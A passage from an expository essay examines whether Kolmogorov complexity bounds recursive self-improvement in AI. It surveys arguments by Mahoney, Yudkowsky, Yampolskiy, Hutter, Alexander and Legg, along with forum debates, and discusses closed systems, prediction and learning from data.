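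After a commenter named Richard questioned the count of states, Boris found a mistake in his correction. Pengvado's method works if size means the length of a program in bits. A stored program can be copied and read like any other data, so the longest-running program of up to N bits needs only a fixed number of extra bits to become a halting solver for all programs up to that length. A Turing machine can't read its own table of states, so it first has to write a description of the 400-state machine onto its tape, which takes additional states. Boris said it was an open question whether a fixed number of extra states would be enough.

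He could still rely on a weaker result, that some machine with fewer than 3N + 6 states prints a number at least as large as BB(N). For N = 100, the machine needs fewer than 306 states, which leaves plenty for the rest of the solver. So some 500-state machine solves the halting problem for all machines of up to 100 states, twice the limit Yudkowsky had thought incredible. Boris concluded that Kolmogorov complexity should be measured in bits, as Yudkowsky had done at the start of the post.

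Yudkowsky conceded with a joke, beginning his reply "drops dead of shock". When a commenter, Toby, asked what probability he would have given, he said it would have been something like 1% and that he was grateful not to have stated it. A note beside the mistaken sentence in the post now points to the correction.

The error matters for how close a solver can come to its upper limit. Measured in bits, the best solver comes within a constant of that limit, whereas Yudkowsky thought there would be a wide gap. This partly supports the skeptic, because complexity of the right kind can increase halting ability almost bit for bit.

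It doesn't make the inference Yudkowsky was attacking valid, though. A program of about 400 bits built around the longest-running program that halts has about the same Kolmogorov complexity as a program of the same length built around a string of coin tosses. But the first solves the halting problem for every program up to nearly its own length, while the second may do nothing at all.

It also gives the skeptic no reason to open the system. Yudkowsky's fallback was that even a superintelligence able to carry out any finite computation couldn't obtain the special machine, by thought or by observation, unless it reasoned in a way that was bound to go wrong at some point. It might hit on the right bits by luck but would have no reliable way to recognize them. The special machine therefore exists but is of no use to a mind that wants to improve itself, and Yudkowsky's main argument still holds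 after the correction.

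## How surveys of the limits of self-improvement used the argument

Mahoney and Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list and a blog, where other readers soon found their mistakes. Yampolskiy brought Mahoney's argument into academic papers in 2015, in two sentences that leave out the closed-system premise and the objections. Several other papers on the limits of self-improvement don't use the argument. One paper had applied the same branch of mathematics to the question a year before Mahoney did and reached the opposite conclusion.

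### Hall's case for unlimited learning

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examined what some AI researchers called the "bootstrap fallacy", the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit. For decades, people had tried to build programs that learn to improve themselves, but all of them stopped improving at a disappointing level. AM and Eurisko came closest to succeeding. Some researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was impossible. Hall asked whether a program could keep improving forever once it passed a certain level of ability, which he called "universality".

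One of Hall's arguments for universality uses Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and uses them all to predict what comes next. Hall points out that this method provably finds any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but one can approximate it by running many programs for a limited number of steps. Since nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations, he concludes that no theorem can show that a learning machine must stop at a fixed level, though he calls the result "only suggestive".

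The complexity ceiling doesn't prevent this kind of progress. The approximating program can be short, and running it for more steps is enough to improve the approximation. Writing down the larger number of steps takes a few more bits, which the logarithmic bound allows.

Hall's conclusion is too strong, and a footnote in his paper suggests why. Given any program that predicts binary digits, one can build a sequence by repeatedly writing down the opposite of the program's next prediction. The program gets every digit wrong, but the sequence is hardly more complex than the program, because the program and a short instruction are enough to produce it. Hall mentions a construction like this to explain why no computable method can be complete. It applies equally to a program that rewrites itself, since the program's whole history is still one computation. There is therefore a fixed limit, as there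 was for the halting problem, and it matters about as little in practice, because hardly anyone needs to predict a sequence built to defeat one particular program.

Hall himself relied more on the example of science. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but he saw no upper limit to what the scientific community can learn in the long run. Anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could also build a community of such machines. Hall therefore thought that self-improvement could go very far. He expected it to start slowly, though, because many machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists. His model is an open system, since scientists do experiments.

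### Von Neumann's critical size

Hall also recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann studied self-reproducing machines to find ones that could get past a "complexity barrier". Yampolskiy quotes the passage in the longer of his two papers. Von Neumann believed in a "critical size" for machines that build other machines. Machines below that size can only build simpler ones, but above it the process "can become explosive", and each machine can build others more complex and capable than itself.

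Von Neumann's claim that ability can grow from one machine to the next is compatible with the complexity ceiling, which limits description length. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his explanation that "complication" was "the potentiality to do things". He was interested in how involved an object's operations are, not how involved the object is. By that standard, the short program that lists every provable theorem would rank very high, although its Kolmogorov complexity is low.

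His machines weren't closed systems either. He imagined them in a large container, picking up parts from a practically unlimited supply floating around them. Identical parts would add little complexity, but the random order in which they drifted past could add a lot.

None of this proves that a critical size exists, because von Neumann never defined "complication" exactly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine could measure the threshold, although they don't assume that any single number defines it for language models. For software, that threshold would be very low, because a program that prints its own code can fit on one line. Such a program may be unable to do anything else, so the ability to make copies can't be what separates programs that improve from programs that stagnate. Zhang and colleagues propose a more demanding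 condition, that the system must be able to simulate its own workings and decide what to change.

### Two sentences in Yampolskiy's papers

Each of Yampolskiy's papers has a section that lists obstacles to RSI, including physical limits on computing, bugs that build up from one generation to the next, and the difficulty of testing something more intelligent than the tester. Mahoney's complexity argument appears twice in the list.

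The first sentence reports the logarithmic bound, which, according to Yampolskiy, implies "a very limited amount of knowledge gain". The second, several paragraphs later, reports an argument that a Turing machine can't output a machine more complex than itself.

These sentences make different claims. If no machine could ever print a more complex one, the nth program could never be more complex than the first, and there would be no need for a logarithm. De Blanc had refuted the second claim on SL4 a week after Mahoney made it, but neither paper mentions this. A reader could easily take the two sentences for separate obstacles, but the first is a correct, proven version of the second. The difference between them is small in practice.

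In the shorter paper, which he presented at a conference on artificial general intelligence, Yampolskiy also gives the wrong reference for the false claim. He cites Mahoney's message of 20 June 2008, the reply to Armstrong about crippled agents, chess and factoring, but the sentence is in Mahoney's message of 15 June. In the longer paper, he correctly cites the 15 June message for the claim about Turing machines, and he cites the 20 June message for the point that nobody can improve on perfect play in a game like checkers. Both messages have the subject line "Is there a model for RSI?", so someone probably merged the two references by mistake.

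Yampolskiy introduces the false claim by suggesting that if intelligence is a resource like energy, a machine that produces more of it may be as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. But unlike energy, Kolmogorov complexity isn't conserved. A program can destroy it by replacing itself with something simple, and a source of random noise can create any amount of it.

"Knowledge" is a better word than "intelligence" for what the logarithmic bound limits. A closed system can't learn many new facts about the world. But neither paper says the bound applies only to closed systems, so a reader might think it limits any self-improving program, including one that reads the internet.

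Yampolskiy's longer paper also contains the complexity premise, though it is easy to miss. He writes that the fundamental open problem is whether a system can deliberately invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". By writing "and so", he assumes that more ability requires more complexity, but he gives no argument for it. Later in the paper, he treats the matter as unsettled and asks how much source code a given level of intelligence needs.

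He even describes a future in which the premise would fail. If intelligence has an upper limit, he expects self-improving systems to reach it and then shrink their source code until they find the smallest program with that level of ability. The final system might then be both simpler and more intelligent than its ancestors.

After reviewing these limits, Yampolskiy still concludes that we are "probably very far" from them. A system that came close to them wouldn't improve forever, but it would look like a superintelligence to us.

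That conclusion is sensible as a claim about the physical limits of computers, but it doesn't fit the logarithmic bound, which restricts a closed system from the first generation. If that bound limited ability, nothing that looked like superintelligence could develop. The conclusion therefore makes sense only if ability can grow without much added complexity, or if real systems take in data. Yampolskiy doesn't choose between these explanations. His case against RSI doesn't depend on Mahoney, since he also offers a proof by contradiction that doesn't use complexity.

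### Four different logarithms

Right after the logarithmic bound, Yampolskiy writes that Yudkowsky "also" considers the possibility of logarithmic returns, given as log(n) + log(log(n)) + … . This formula measures something different from the bound on complexity, log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, although the two look almost the same.

The source is Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional ability an AI gets from investing in faster computers or better algorithms for itself. If the returns are good enough, each improvement makes a bigger one possible, but if they are poor, the process dies out. Yampolskiy mentions Yudkowsky's names for three possible courses: "fizzle", "combust" and "explode".

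If returns are logarithmic, n units of work produce log₂ n units of ability, so a million units of work produce about 20 units of ability and a billion produce about 30. In Mahoney's bound, n is the number of generations, and the result is a number of bits in a program's shortest description.

Either can be true without the other. In the version of de Blanc's machine that prints t + i, complexity grows only logarithmically, but the score rises by 1 every generation. Conversely, a company might feed its AI enormous amounts of new data, so that the AI's complexity grows quickly, but get only logarithmic returns on its work.

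Mahoney's bound is a theorem about closed systems, whereas logarithmic returns are only one possibility, which evidence could refute. Yudkowsky wanted people on all sides to write down their return curves and compare them with history. Logarithmic returns also don't imply that progress slows down, because if the amount of work doubles every year, they produce the same gain every year.

In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018), Alexey Turchin confuses the logarithms more openly. He assumes that each kind of self-improvement brings only logarithmic gains in efficiency and cites Mahoney's 2010 paper as partial support, though he admits that the claim is "rather vague". Mahoney's proof doesn't support this assumption, because a limit on the length of programs implies nothing about gains from faster chips or better training. Turchin has better evidence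 from chess, where the number of moves a program can look ahead grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of positions it examines.

Turchin counts about 30 kinds of improvement and assumes, pessimistically, that each doubles the AI's ability once and then stops. Multiplied together, the doublings give 2³⁰, or more than a billion, so he thinks an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence without any RSI. The figure of 30 and the doublings are guesses, and the multiplication works only if the improvements don't interfere with each other. But many small gains can add up to a large one. Turchin's list also includes reading the internet and doing experiments, so the logarithmic bound wouldn't apply to his AI even if it did limit ability.

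A fourth logarithmic argument comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) gives five reasons: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, resources and the laws of physics set limits, and intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. None of these reasons involves Kolmogorov complexity or Mahoney.

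For the last of these, he cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In each case, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He also notes that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

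However, whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. The study measured chess and Go by Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Turchin suggests counting an AI as ten times more intelligent if it wins ten times as often as it loses, and on that measure the same chess programs have improved exponentially.

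| Whose logarithm | What n counts | What grows like log n | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney | Generations of a closed system | Kolmogorov complexity in bits | Theorem |
| Yudkowsky | Work invested in self-improvement | Ability gained | One possibility among several |
| Turchin | Effort on one kind of improvement | Efficiency gained | Assumption, with some support from chess |
| Thorstad | Computing power | Scores on tasks such as chess | Past performance |

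Thorstad's critique is mainly about speed. He says his reasons don't show that the singularity hypothesis is physically impossible, but do mean that its defenders need much stronger arguments for such fast growth. The complexity ceiling is irrelevant to that dispute. His reasons also apply to open systems, because a company with all the data it wants may still have to wait for someone to build a power plant or chip factory.

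### Limits from other mathematics

Marcus Hutter doesn't mention the complexity ceiling in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), although he had included the theorem in his 2007 survey of algorithmic information theory. He instead finds a possible limit to an intelligence explosion in the definition of intelligence.

Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its average performance over all environments, with simple environments counting for more than complex ones. The agent's own complexity doesn't affect the score. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions, so no computer can run it exactly, but computers can approximate it more and more closely.

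Hutter isn't convinced that a maximum score rules out an intelligence explosion, even though nobody can improve on a perfect score, as with perfect play in tic-tac-toe. Near the maximum, a tiny difference in score might decide which agent wins every contest, just as a split second can decide a race. The scale is also partly a matter of choice. If a chess program's score I approaches 1, rescaling it as 1/(1 − I) makes it go to infinity, although he doubts that this would be a real explosion. People may also be so far below the maximum that a large but limited increase would look like an explosion to us.

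Hutter comes closest to Mahoney's position when he imagines a virtual society that runs on a fixed amount of computing power. An intelligence explosion there "seems implausible" to him, even if its members improve their algorithms. But the limit in this case is computing power, which the complexity ceiling does not depend on. Hutter uses information theory only to describe what outsiders would see. A very advanced society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise, so outsiders might not recognize any intelligence in it.

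The mathematician Samuel Alexander proved a theorem about machines that design other machines. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. The ordinal ω comes after all the counting numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω × 2 and ω². A program can stand for an ordinal by printing programs that stand for smaller ones. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the programs for all the counting numbers stands for ω.

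Finding programs for larger and larger ordinals, and knowing that they are valid, takes some ingenuity. Alexander therefore imagines an agent alone in an empty room that does nothing but state facts forever. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a valid program.

Suppose a parent machine designs a child, knows the child's code, and knows that everything the child believes is true. The parent can write a program that prints every ordinal program the child will ever recognize. It knows that all of these are valid, so it knows its own program is valid too. That program stands for an ordinal greater than all the child's, so the parent is more intelligent than the child. Ordinals can't decrease forever, so any line of such machines must end.

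Alexander takes this as a reason for skepticism, though not as a proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible. His limit is much stricter than the logarithmic bound, which allows successors to become slightly more complex forever. It also depends on what the parent knows, whereas the complexity ceiling holds even for a parent that knows nothing about its child. Alexander thinks his argument still applies to some extent when the child interacts with the outside world, because at any moment the child has made only finitely many observations, and someone could tell the parent what they were.

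Alexander mentions Kolmogorov complexity only as an example of a measure he doesn't want. If ordinary numbers measured intelligence, a line of agents in which each was at least one unit smarter than the last would eventually overtake any agent. Alexander sees no reason why that must happen, since a master agent might design better and better assistants forever and still keep all of them less intelligent than itself.

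The weak point is the assumption in Alexander's theorem that the parent knows its child to be truthful. If a machine makes an exact copy of itself, the copy can't be less intelligent than the original, so the original can't know both the copy's code and its truthfulness. The theorem therefore doesn't cover even a machine that copies itself. Engineers who build AI systems usually know the code, but they can judge a system's reliability only from test results, which don't provide the kind of certainty the proof requires.

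Alexander points out another way to escape the result. Two machines could design a child together, each writing part of the code and keeping it secret from the other. Neither would know the whole program, so the child could be more intelligent than both of them.

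## The prediction version in later online debates

In 2023 a Twitter user called Anton (@atroyn) gave the argument a new form by defining intelligence as accurate prediction. Earlier versions gave no reason to believe the complexity premise, but this definition seems to supply one. The user DaemonicSigil quoted most of Anton's thread and answered it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, in *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*. The forum's *Kolmogorov Complexity* index dates the answer to 30 June 2023.

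### From prediction to a contradiction

The argument compares a program p1 with a successor p2. Their Kolmogorov complexities are k1 and k2.

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the state of the world correctly from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. Predicting more of the world more accurately means expressing more of the world's complexity, so a more intelligent program must be more complex than a less intelligent one.
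4. If a program simpler than p1 could predict equally well, there would be a contradiction, because k1 was "the minimal expression of intelligence at that level".
5. RSI requires p1 to print a program p2 that predicts better, so k2 must be greater than k1.
6. That is a contradiction, because a program can't print anything more complex than itself.

The definition in step 1 is reasonable for many purposes, but it ignores time. Under it, a program that takes a year to work out tomorrow's weather would count as intelligent. Several commenters objected that speed is one of the main things a program could improve.

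Step 2 is true but ambiguous, since programs with different code can make the same predictions. DaemonicSigil takes k to measure the rule that turns observations into predictions, however it is coded. But one commenter noticed that p1 both predicts and prints a successor. A program could always predict 0 but also store an excellent predictor a million bits long and print it on request. Its own predictions would follow about the simplest rule possible, while its successor's rule may be enormously complex. The complexity ceiling still holds, because it counts everything p1 needs in order to print p2, including the stored copy. But step 4 requires k1 to measure only p1's skill at prediction, while step 6 requires it to measure the whole program.

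Step 6 claims that a successor can't be more complex than the original, which de Blanc refuted on SL4 in 2008. DaemonicSigil accepted the claim too, writing that the successor has "less than or equal" complexity, "but so what?" Another commenter gave the correct version, in which the successor's complexity can exceed the original's by a constant. The step also requires a closed system. DaemonicSigil mentioned this only in a footnote, writing that the limit holds if the original writes its successor before observing the world. Without that condition, the argument would also seem to rule out evolution and a child's learning, as one commenter complained.

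### Mistakes take bits to describe

DaemonicSigil's main objection is to step 3. An ideal reasoner would start with a probability for every hypothesis and update them correctly as evidence came in. Its starting probabilities are enough to describe it, and a short rule such as Solomonoff's can specify them. A worse reasoner goes wrong in its own way on each set of observations, and describing those mistakes takes extra bits, so bad predictors can be almost arbitrarily complex.

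A commenter illustrated this with a ball thrown on the Moon. Program p1 stores a hundred points along the ball's path and joins them with straight lines. Program p2 calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its starting velocity and the Moon's gravity. p2 predicts better because the real path curves slightly above the straight lines. It also stores only five numbers, compared with 200 for p1, which needs two coordinates for each point.

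Counting stored numbers exaggerates the difference, though. If the hundred points lay exactly on the parabola, a short program could calculate them all, and k1 would be only a little greater than k2. The example works much better with real measurements, which contain errors. If the last five binary digits of each coordinate are noise, p1 contains about 1,000 bits that can't be calculated from any formula and only make its predictions worse.

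The same commenter gave two more cases. In the first, one program might have complete data on a projectile, down to the atom, but none on a second projectile that is about to hit it, while another program has only the mass, position and velocity of both. In the second, a program might use several megabytes of false data.

In the Moon example, p1 could even improve itself without new data. A version of p1 that included a short, standard procedure for fitting a parabola to a list of points could print a successor much like p2. The successor would be more accurate and less complex than the program that printed it, which would be impossible if step 3 were true.

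This refutes step 3 as a general rule, but it doesn't show that every good predictor can be simple. DaemonicSigil's ideal reasoner is a poor example because the post has to add "an approximation scheme" to make it computable, and the approximation can't have all of the ideal's powers.

### If p1 is the shortest program at its level

Other commenters thought DaemonicSigil had misread step 4. On their reading, p1 must be the shortest program that predicts at least as well as it does, so the program full of noisy measurements doesn't qualify.

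Suppose, then, that p1 is the shortest program whose predictions reach some standard, and that p2 reaches a higher one. Since p2 also meets the lower standard, it can't be shorter than the shortest program that does. Taking complexity as program length, we get

K(p2) ≥ K(p1).

@atroyn wrote about predicting "equally accurately" rather than "at least as well", and if the accuracy must be exactly equal, even this inequality can fail. For example, a program that predicts the sequence 010101… perfectly is shorter than one written to get every tenth digit wrong.

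The ceiling, meanwhile, gives

K(p2) ≤ K(p1) + c.

The two are consistent. The successor must be at least as complex as p1 and can be only slightly more complex, so its complexity falls within a narrow range. For a line of successors, the logarithmic bound widens this range only slightly.

Whether a few bits are enough depends on what the program has to predict. On the sequence 010101…, a program that always predicts 0 is right half the time. A program that predicts the opposite of the last digit is always right and is only a few bits longer. The numbers in a telephone directory follow no useful pattern, so each additional entry a program gets right makes it longer by about as many bits as the entry contains. On the charitable reading, a closed system may improve a lot where the world has short rules it has not yet found, and hardly at all where the world is like a directory. In the argument,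 @atroyn doesn't say how much of the world is like a directory.

The reading also, oddly, requires the first self-improving AI to be the shortest program at its level. As one commenter pointed out, most programs are not, and an AI written by people is unlikely to be an exception. Programmers leave in duplicated code, old features and mistakes, and they usually can't tell how much shorter a program could be. If p1 is a million bits longer than it needs to be, there may be much better predictors that are no more complex than p1, and the ceiling doesn't prevent p1 from printing one.

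One commenter saw no reason why even a shortest program couldn't do something we would call RSI before making each prediction. It might build a series of better and better predictors in its own memory and answer with the last one. From outside, it would still be one program of fixed complexity that takes a long time to answer. Denis had made a similar point on SL4 about a program that keeps changing its list of moves.

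### Legg's theorem about powerful predictors

The commenter who corrected the ceiling also thought @atroyn might be "onto something", and cited a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a simple program could learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s up to a high level of complexity, with no limit on its running time or on how much of the sequence it sees. The program "learns" a sequence if, after finitely many mistakes, it predicts every further digit correctly.

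The answer is no. For any predictor p, the construction in Hall's footnote gives a sequence that p always gets wrong and that is at most slightly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to N, this one must lie above N, so

N < K(p) + c.

This has the same form as the result about halting solvers. Legg also shows that some predictor with a complexity of about N + 2 log₂ N bits learns all those sequences, so the limit is nearly reachable. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 1,000,040 bits, plus a constant.

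The complexity premise is true, and @atroyn's conclusion nearly follows, if intelligence means the highest N for which a program can learn every sequence of complexity up to N. Under that definition, a closed system's intelligence can never rise more than slightly above the system's starting complexity. But it may start far below that limit. A program with a billion bits of complexity might fail on quite simple sequences, and it could then improve a great deal without contradicting the theorem.

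The theorem is also about learning every sequence up to a certain complexity, and simple predictors can learn many sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a short program can learn to predict a gigabyte of random data repeated forever by memorizing its input until it repeats. In a LessWrong discussion of Legg's paper, one participant objected that the predictor would take up a gigabyte once it had learned. Its memory would grow to that size, but the theorem is about the complexity of the program before it has seen any data.

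The sequences that require complex predictors take extremely long to compute. Legg proves that one fixed, short program can learn any sequence whose nth digit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, apart from a few slow digits at the start. Any program that computes one of the difficult sequences must therefore exceed that limit repeatedly. At the 300th digit the limit is already about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Legg calls such sequences "practically impossible to compute". If no natural process requires that much computation, an AI would never encounter one of these sequences.

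A skeptic can fairly reply that Legg's short program is useless in practice. To predict the 21st digit, it runs about two million programs for about two million steps each, or more than four trillion steps in total. It may also make a huge number of mistakes before it stops making them. A program that has to start predicting well quickly, on an ordinary computer, may need a lot of built-in knowledge. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which allows unlimited time and data.

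In December 2010, Anna Salamon asked on LessWrong how short a program could be if it had to reach a given level of intelligence with unlimited computing steps. Her measure of intelligence, which she credited to Legg, was a weighted average over all environments, like Hutter's. She expected the answer to be "pretty small". One reply was that great intelligence is necessarily very complex. Both can be right, depending on how intelligence is defined, because a single failure violates the condition in Legg's theorem but may hardly affect an average. For example, Salamon's measure gives an environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits a weight of roughly 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

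Another forum skeptic, who accepted that people could create superhuman AI but doubted that AI could optimize itself, quoted a different result from Legg's paper. Any consistent system of mathematical axioms rich enough to state such claims has a level of N beyond which nobody can use it to prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to N. For reasonable choices of axioms and machine, Legg puts that level at around 1,000 bits. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

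This would be an obstacle for an AI that refused to adopt a successor without a proof that it had this power. But the same theorem applies to human mathematicians, so it can't explain why people would succeed where a machine fails. Both could test a new predictor without proving anything about it. @atroyn's thread also touched on how an AI could know that its successor was better, which had been Mahoney's main worry in June 2008. DaemonicSigil thought the thread's approach to this question was doomed because it was still about complexity, and recommended work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on the axioms such systems reason with.

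### Better code that the AI cannot write

A LessWrong user called contravariant raised the problem seven years before @atroyn, in a question titled "Does Kolmogorov complexity imply a bound on self-improving AI?", which LessWrong dates to 14 February 2016. The question didn't define intelligence, as prediction or otherwise. If S is the source code of an intelligence better than every program with a complexity below K, and an AI's own size is below K, then the AI can never print S, however often it rewrites its code. It could print a list of all possible strings, which would include S, but it couldn't identify S in the list.

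For a single program this is true by definition, and a line of successors can get only slightly further. The important assumption is that S exists. There are three possibilities: beyond some complexity there may be no better intelligence to find, the AI may gain the missing complexity from somewhere, or it may remain stuck below S.

One commenter favored the first possibility, at least for practical purposes. It requires only that somebody could write a general recipe for thinking that is not too many orders of magnitude longer than everything humanity has written so far, and that no other way of thinking would do better, regardless of hardware. The commenter added that a machine's size hardly affects its Kolmogorov complexity, because greatly increasing an already enormous number of artificial neurons may change only a few characters of the description. A second commenter rejected the first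 possibility, arguing that some Turing machine can always solve a problem that another can't, and thought that programs obviously gain complexity by learning.

The second commenter also questioned whether a better program has to be more complex, citing AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo played better than almost every human but was surely less complex than a human mind. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of a mind's complexity has nothing to do with Go. A fair comparison would include only the knowledge a person uses to play, and nobody knows how many bits that is. The ball on the Moon is a cleaner example, since both programs do the same job.

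Someone else argued that the Kolmogorov complexity of a human-level AI must be very low, because a short program could specify a test of intelligence, run every possible program on it for some huge number of steps, and print the best one. Another participant doubted this because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no method beats all others when every possible environment counts equally. The reply was that if simpler environments are more likely, some programs are better than others. Everyone agreed that the search would be hopelessly slow, but it answers contravariant's question, since a closed system could print something much more capable than anything people could write directly. How capable depends on whether the test resembles the world the AI has to work in.

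Some commenters in 2016 remembered that Yudkowsky had covered the subject in *Complexity and Intelligence* in 2008. DaemonicSigil's 2023 post doesn't mention that essay but reaches one of the same conclusions, that more complexity doesn't make a better program. McCabe had made the same point on SL4 before either of them. The claim of a flat ceiling lasted just as long, reappearing in 2015 and 2023.

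The most sweeping claim came in July 2025, when Max Schlereth, posting on the forum Hacker News as ICBTheory (2025), argued in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* that Kolmogorov complexity rules out artificial general intelligence (AGI), with or without self-improvement. Schlereth wrote that many real problems, especially those involving social meaning, are "formally incompressible and thus unlearnable by any finite algorithm". Several readers answered that human brains deal with such problems, so either brains do something no physical machine could do or the proof is mistaken. One pointed out that an AI could memorize people's solutions to the few problems that really were incompressible. Another accepted that any system must be bad at some tasks if the list of tasks is infinite, but didn't think this meant much. Legg's theorem supports that weaker claim. Schlereth's stronger claim is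 harder to defend, because Chaitin proved that no consistent system of axioms can show that any particular string has a complexity above a certain fixed level. Above that level, nobody could prove that a particular social problem is incompressible. Schlereth (2025) relies on the same theorem in a later paper to argue that an algorithm can't recognize insights from outside its own frame of reference.

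## The reply that real systems take in data

The question of whether a machine can do more than its maker put into it predates the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. In 1952 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, published "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" He answered yes, because a machine can draw on sources that its designer didn't supply. For example, a chess machine could try moves suggested by a physical noise source and keep the ones that beat human opponents, so neither the moves nor the results would come from the designer.

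The same answer works against the argument from the complexity ceiling, because the ceiling counts a program's input as well as the program. For a line of successors that keeps receiving data, the bound is

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(observations) + K(n) + c.

The proof uses the same loop as before, plus a record of what data came in and when, so that the loop can give each program the right data at the right time. This record adds a term to the bound. The term disappears if no data came in, which restores the logarithmic bound, but it can be far larger than all the other terms if gigabytes did.

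McCabe wrote on SL4, in a one-sentence "aside", that the input to any real device is so complex that "the whole issue is moot". Readers of DaemonicSigil's 2023 post developed this reply. One asked whether @atroyn meant the complexity of the program alone or of the program together with its data. An interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, has a fixed and fairly low complexity, yet it can behave like any program someone gives it. Another reader pointed out that a capable AI can look things up, so the complexity of its code doesn't fully measure what it can do unless that code includes Wikipedia and whoever might edit Wikipedia just before the AI consults it.

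### Counting observations and actions

In the 2016 LessWrong discussion of contravariant's question, one commenter tried to quantify the reply. Sealed programs of N bits have only about 2^N possible outputs, because there are about 2^N such programs and each produces one output. The commenter estimated that if a program has also made O bits of observations and taken A bits of actions, the number of possible outcomes grows to roughly 2^(N+O+A), where O and A may be far larger than N.

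This count is too high, because a deterministic agent's actions follow from its program and what it has observed so far, so they add no further possibilities. If an agent makes three yes-or-no observations and chooses between two actions after each one, 64 histories are possible in principle, but any one program can produce only eight of them, one for each pattern of observations. The count should therefore be about 2^(N+O). If the agent tosses a physical coin to decide what to do, the toss adds a bit, which counts as an input like any other.

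The commenter had noticed part of the problem and added that the figure was an overestimate. According to the comment, the correct amount to add to N is the joint entropy of the observations and actions, roughly the average number of bits needed to record both. For a deterministic agent whose program we know, that is just the entropy of the observations.

Actions still matter because they determine what the agent observes. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a million. Someone who asks "is it this one?" about twenty of the items will almost certainly hear "no" every time and learn almost nothing. Experiments are like these questions, so a more intelligent agent can learn more from the same number of experiments by choosing them well.

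The commenter expected memory and computing time to limit real AIs more tightly than complexity does, but added that an AI's programmers write only its first N bits, however much it later observes. If they want it to behave in a specific, complex way in many different environments, that complexity probably has to come from the code, and a small mistake there could lead to a completely different one of those 2^(N+O) outcomes.

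### Ten million bits of genes

Mahoney's own figures illustrate how much a system can gain by taking in data. In his first message about RSI, he estimated that human brains can learn 10⁹ bits of knowledge, which they store in 10¹⁵ synapses, although their genetic information is only 10⁷ bits. He listed this as an argument for RSI, since a brain that can hold 10⁹ bits should be able to understand the 10⁷ bits that specify it.

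If the figures are right, and the knowledge can't be compressed any further, genes account for at most 1% of it. The other 99% came from outside. Every educated adult is therefore a system that has become about a hundred times more complex than its starting program, and no theorem forbids this. (Mahoney's later definition, which allowed no outside information, stops it from counting as RSI.)

The figures are rough. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so its raw size is about 6 billion bits, which is more than Mahoney thought a person could learn. He presumably counted only the small part that shapes the brain. Whether people learn more information than their genes contain therefore depends on which bits we count.

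An ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second can deliver a billion bits (125 megabytes) in ten seconds. A person who took 30 years to learn a billion bits would average about one bit per second, a tiny fraction of what the eyes take in. People and machines both receive bits easily and learn nothing from most of them.

### Noise, structure and relevance

Yudkowsky noted in *Complexity and Intelligence* that random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, yet it makes a program no better at anything. McCabe was right that real input is hugely complex, but much of that complexity is noise from cameras and microphones.

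A measure of useful input has to leave out noise. Finzi and colleagues propose one called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". They find the model that, with a limited amount of computing, gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the size of that model. They count the unpredictable remainder separately, as a kind of entropy.

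They also give a rough way to estimate it, by tracking a neural network's loss, or average prediction error, during training. The loss starts high and falls as the network finds patterns. The area between this falling curve and its final level approximates how much the network has absorbed. The area is close to zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very repetitive data, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large only for data with patterns that take a long time to learn.

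One of their examples is a set of animal photographs. The photographs contain a lot of structure, and a network trained on them can learn features useful for other tasks. Randomly shuffling the pixels of each photograph makes the entropy very high but leaves almost nothing to learn. Configuration files full of random passwords and file paths have the same problem.

Even learnable data may be irrelevant to the task. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure helps with a particular task. An AI trying to design a battery may learn a great deal from a million recorded chess games without getting any closer to a design.

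### The coin nobody has looked at

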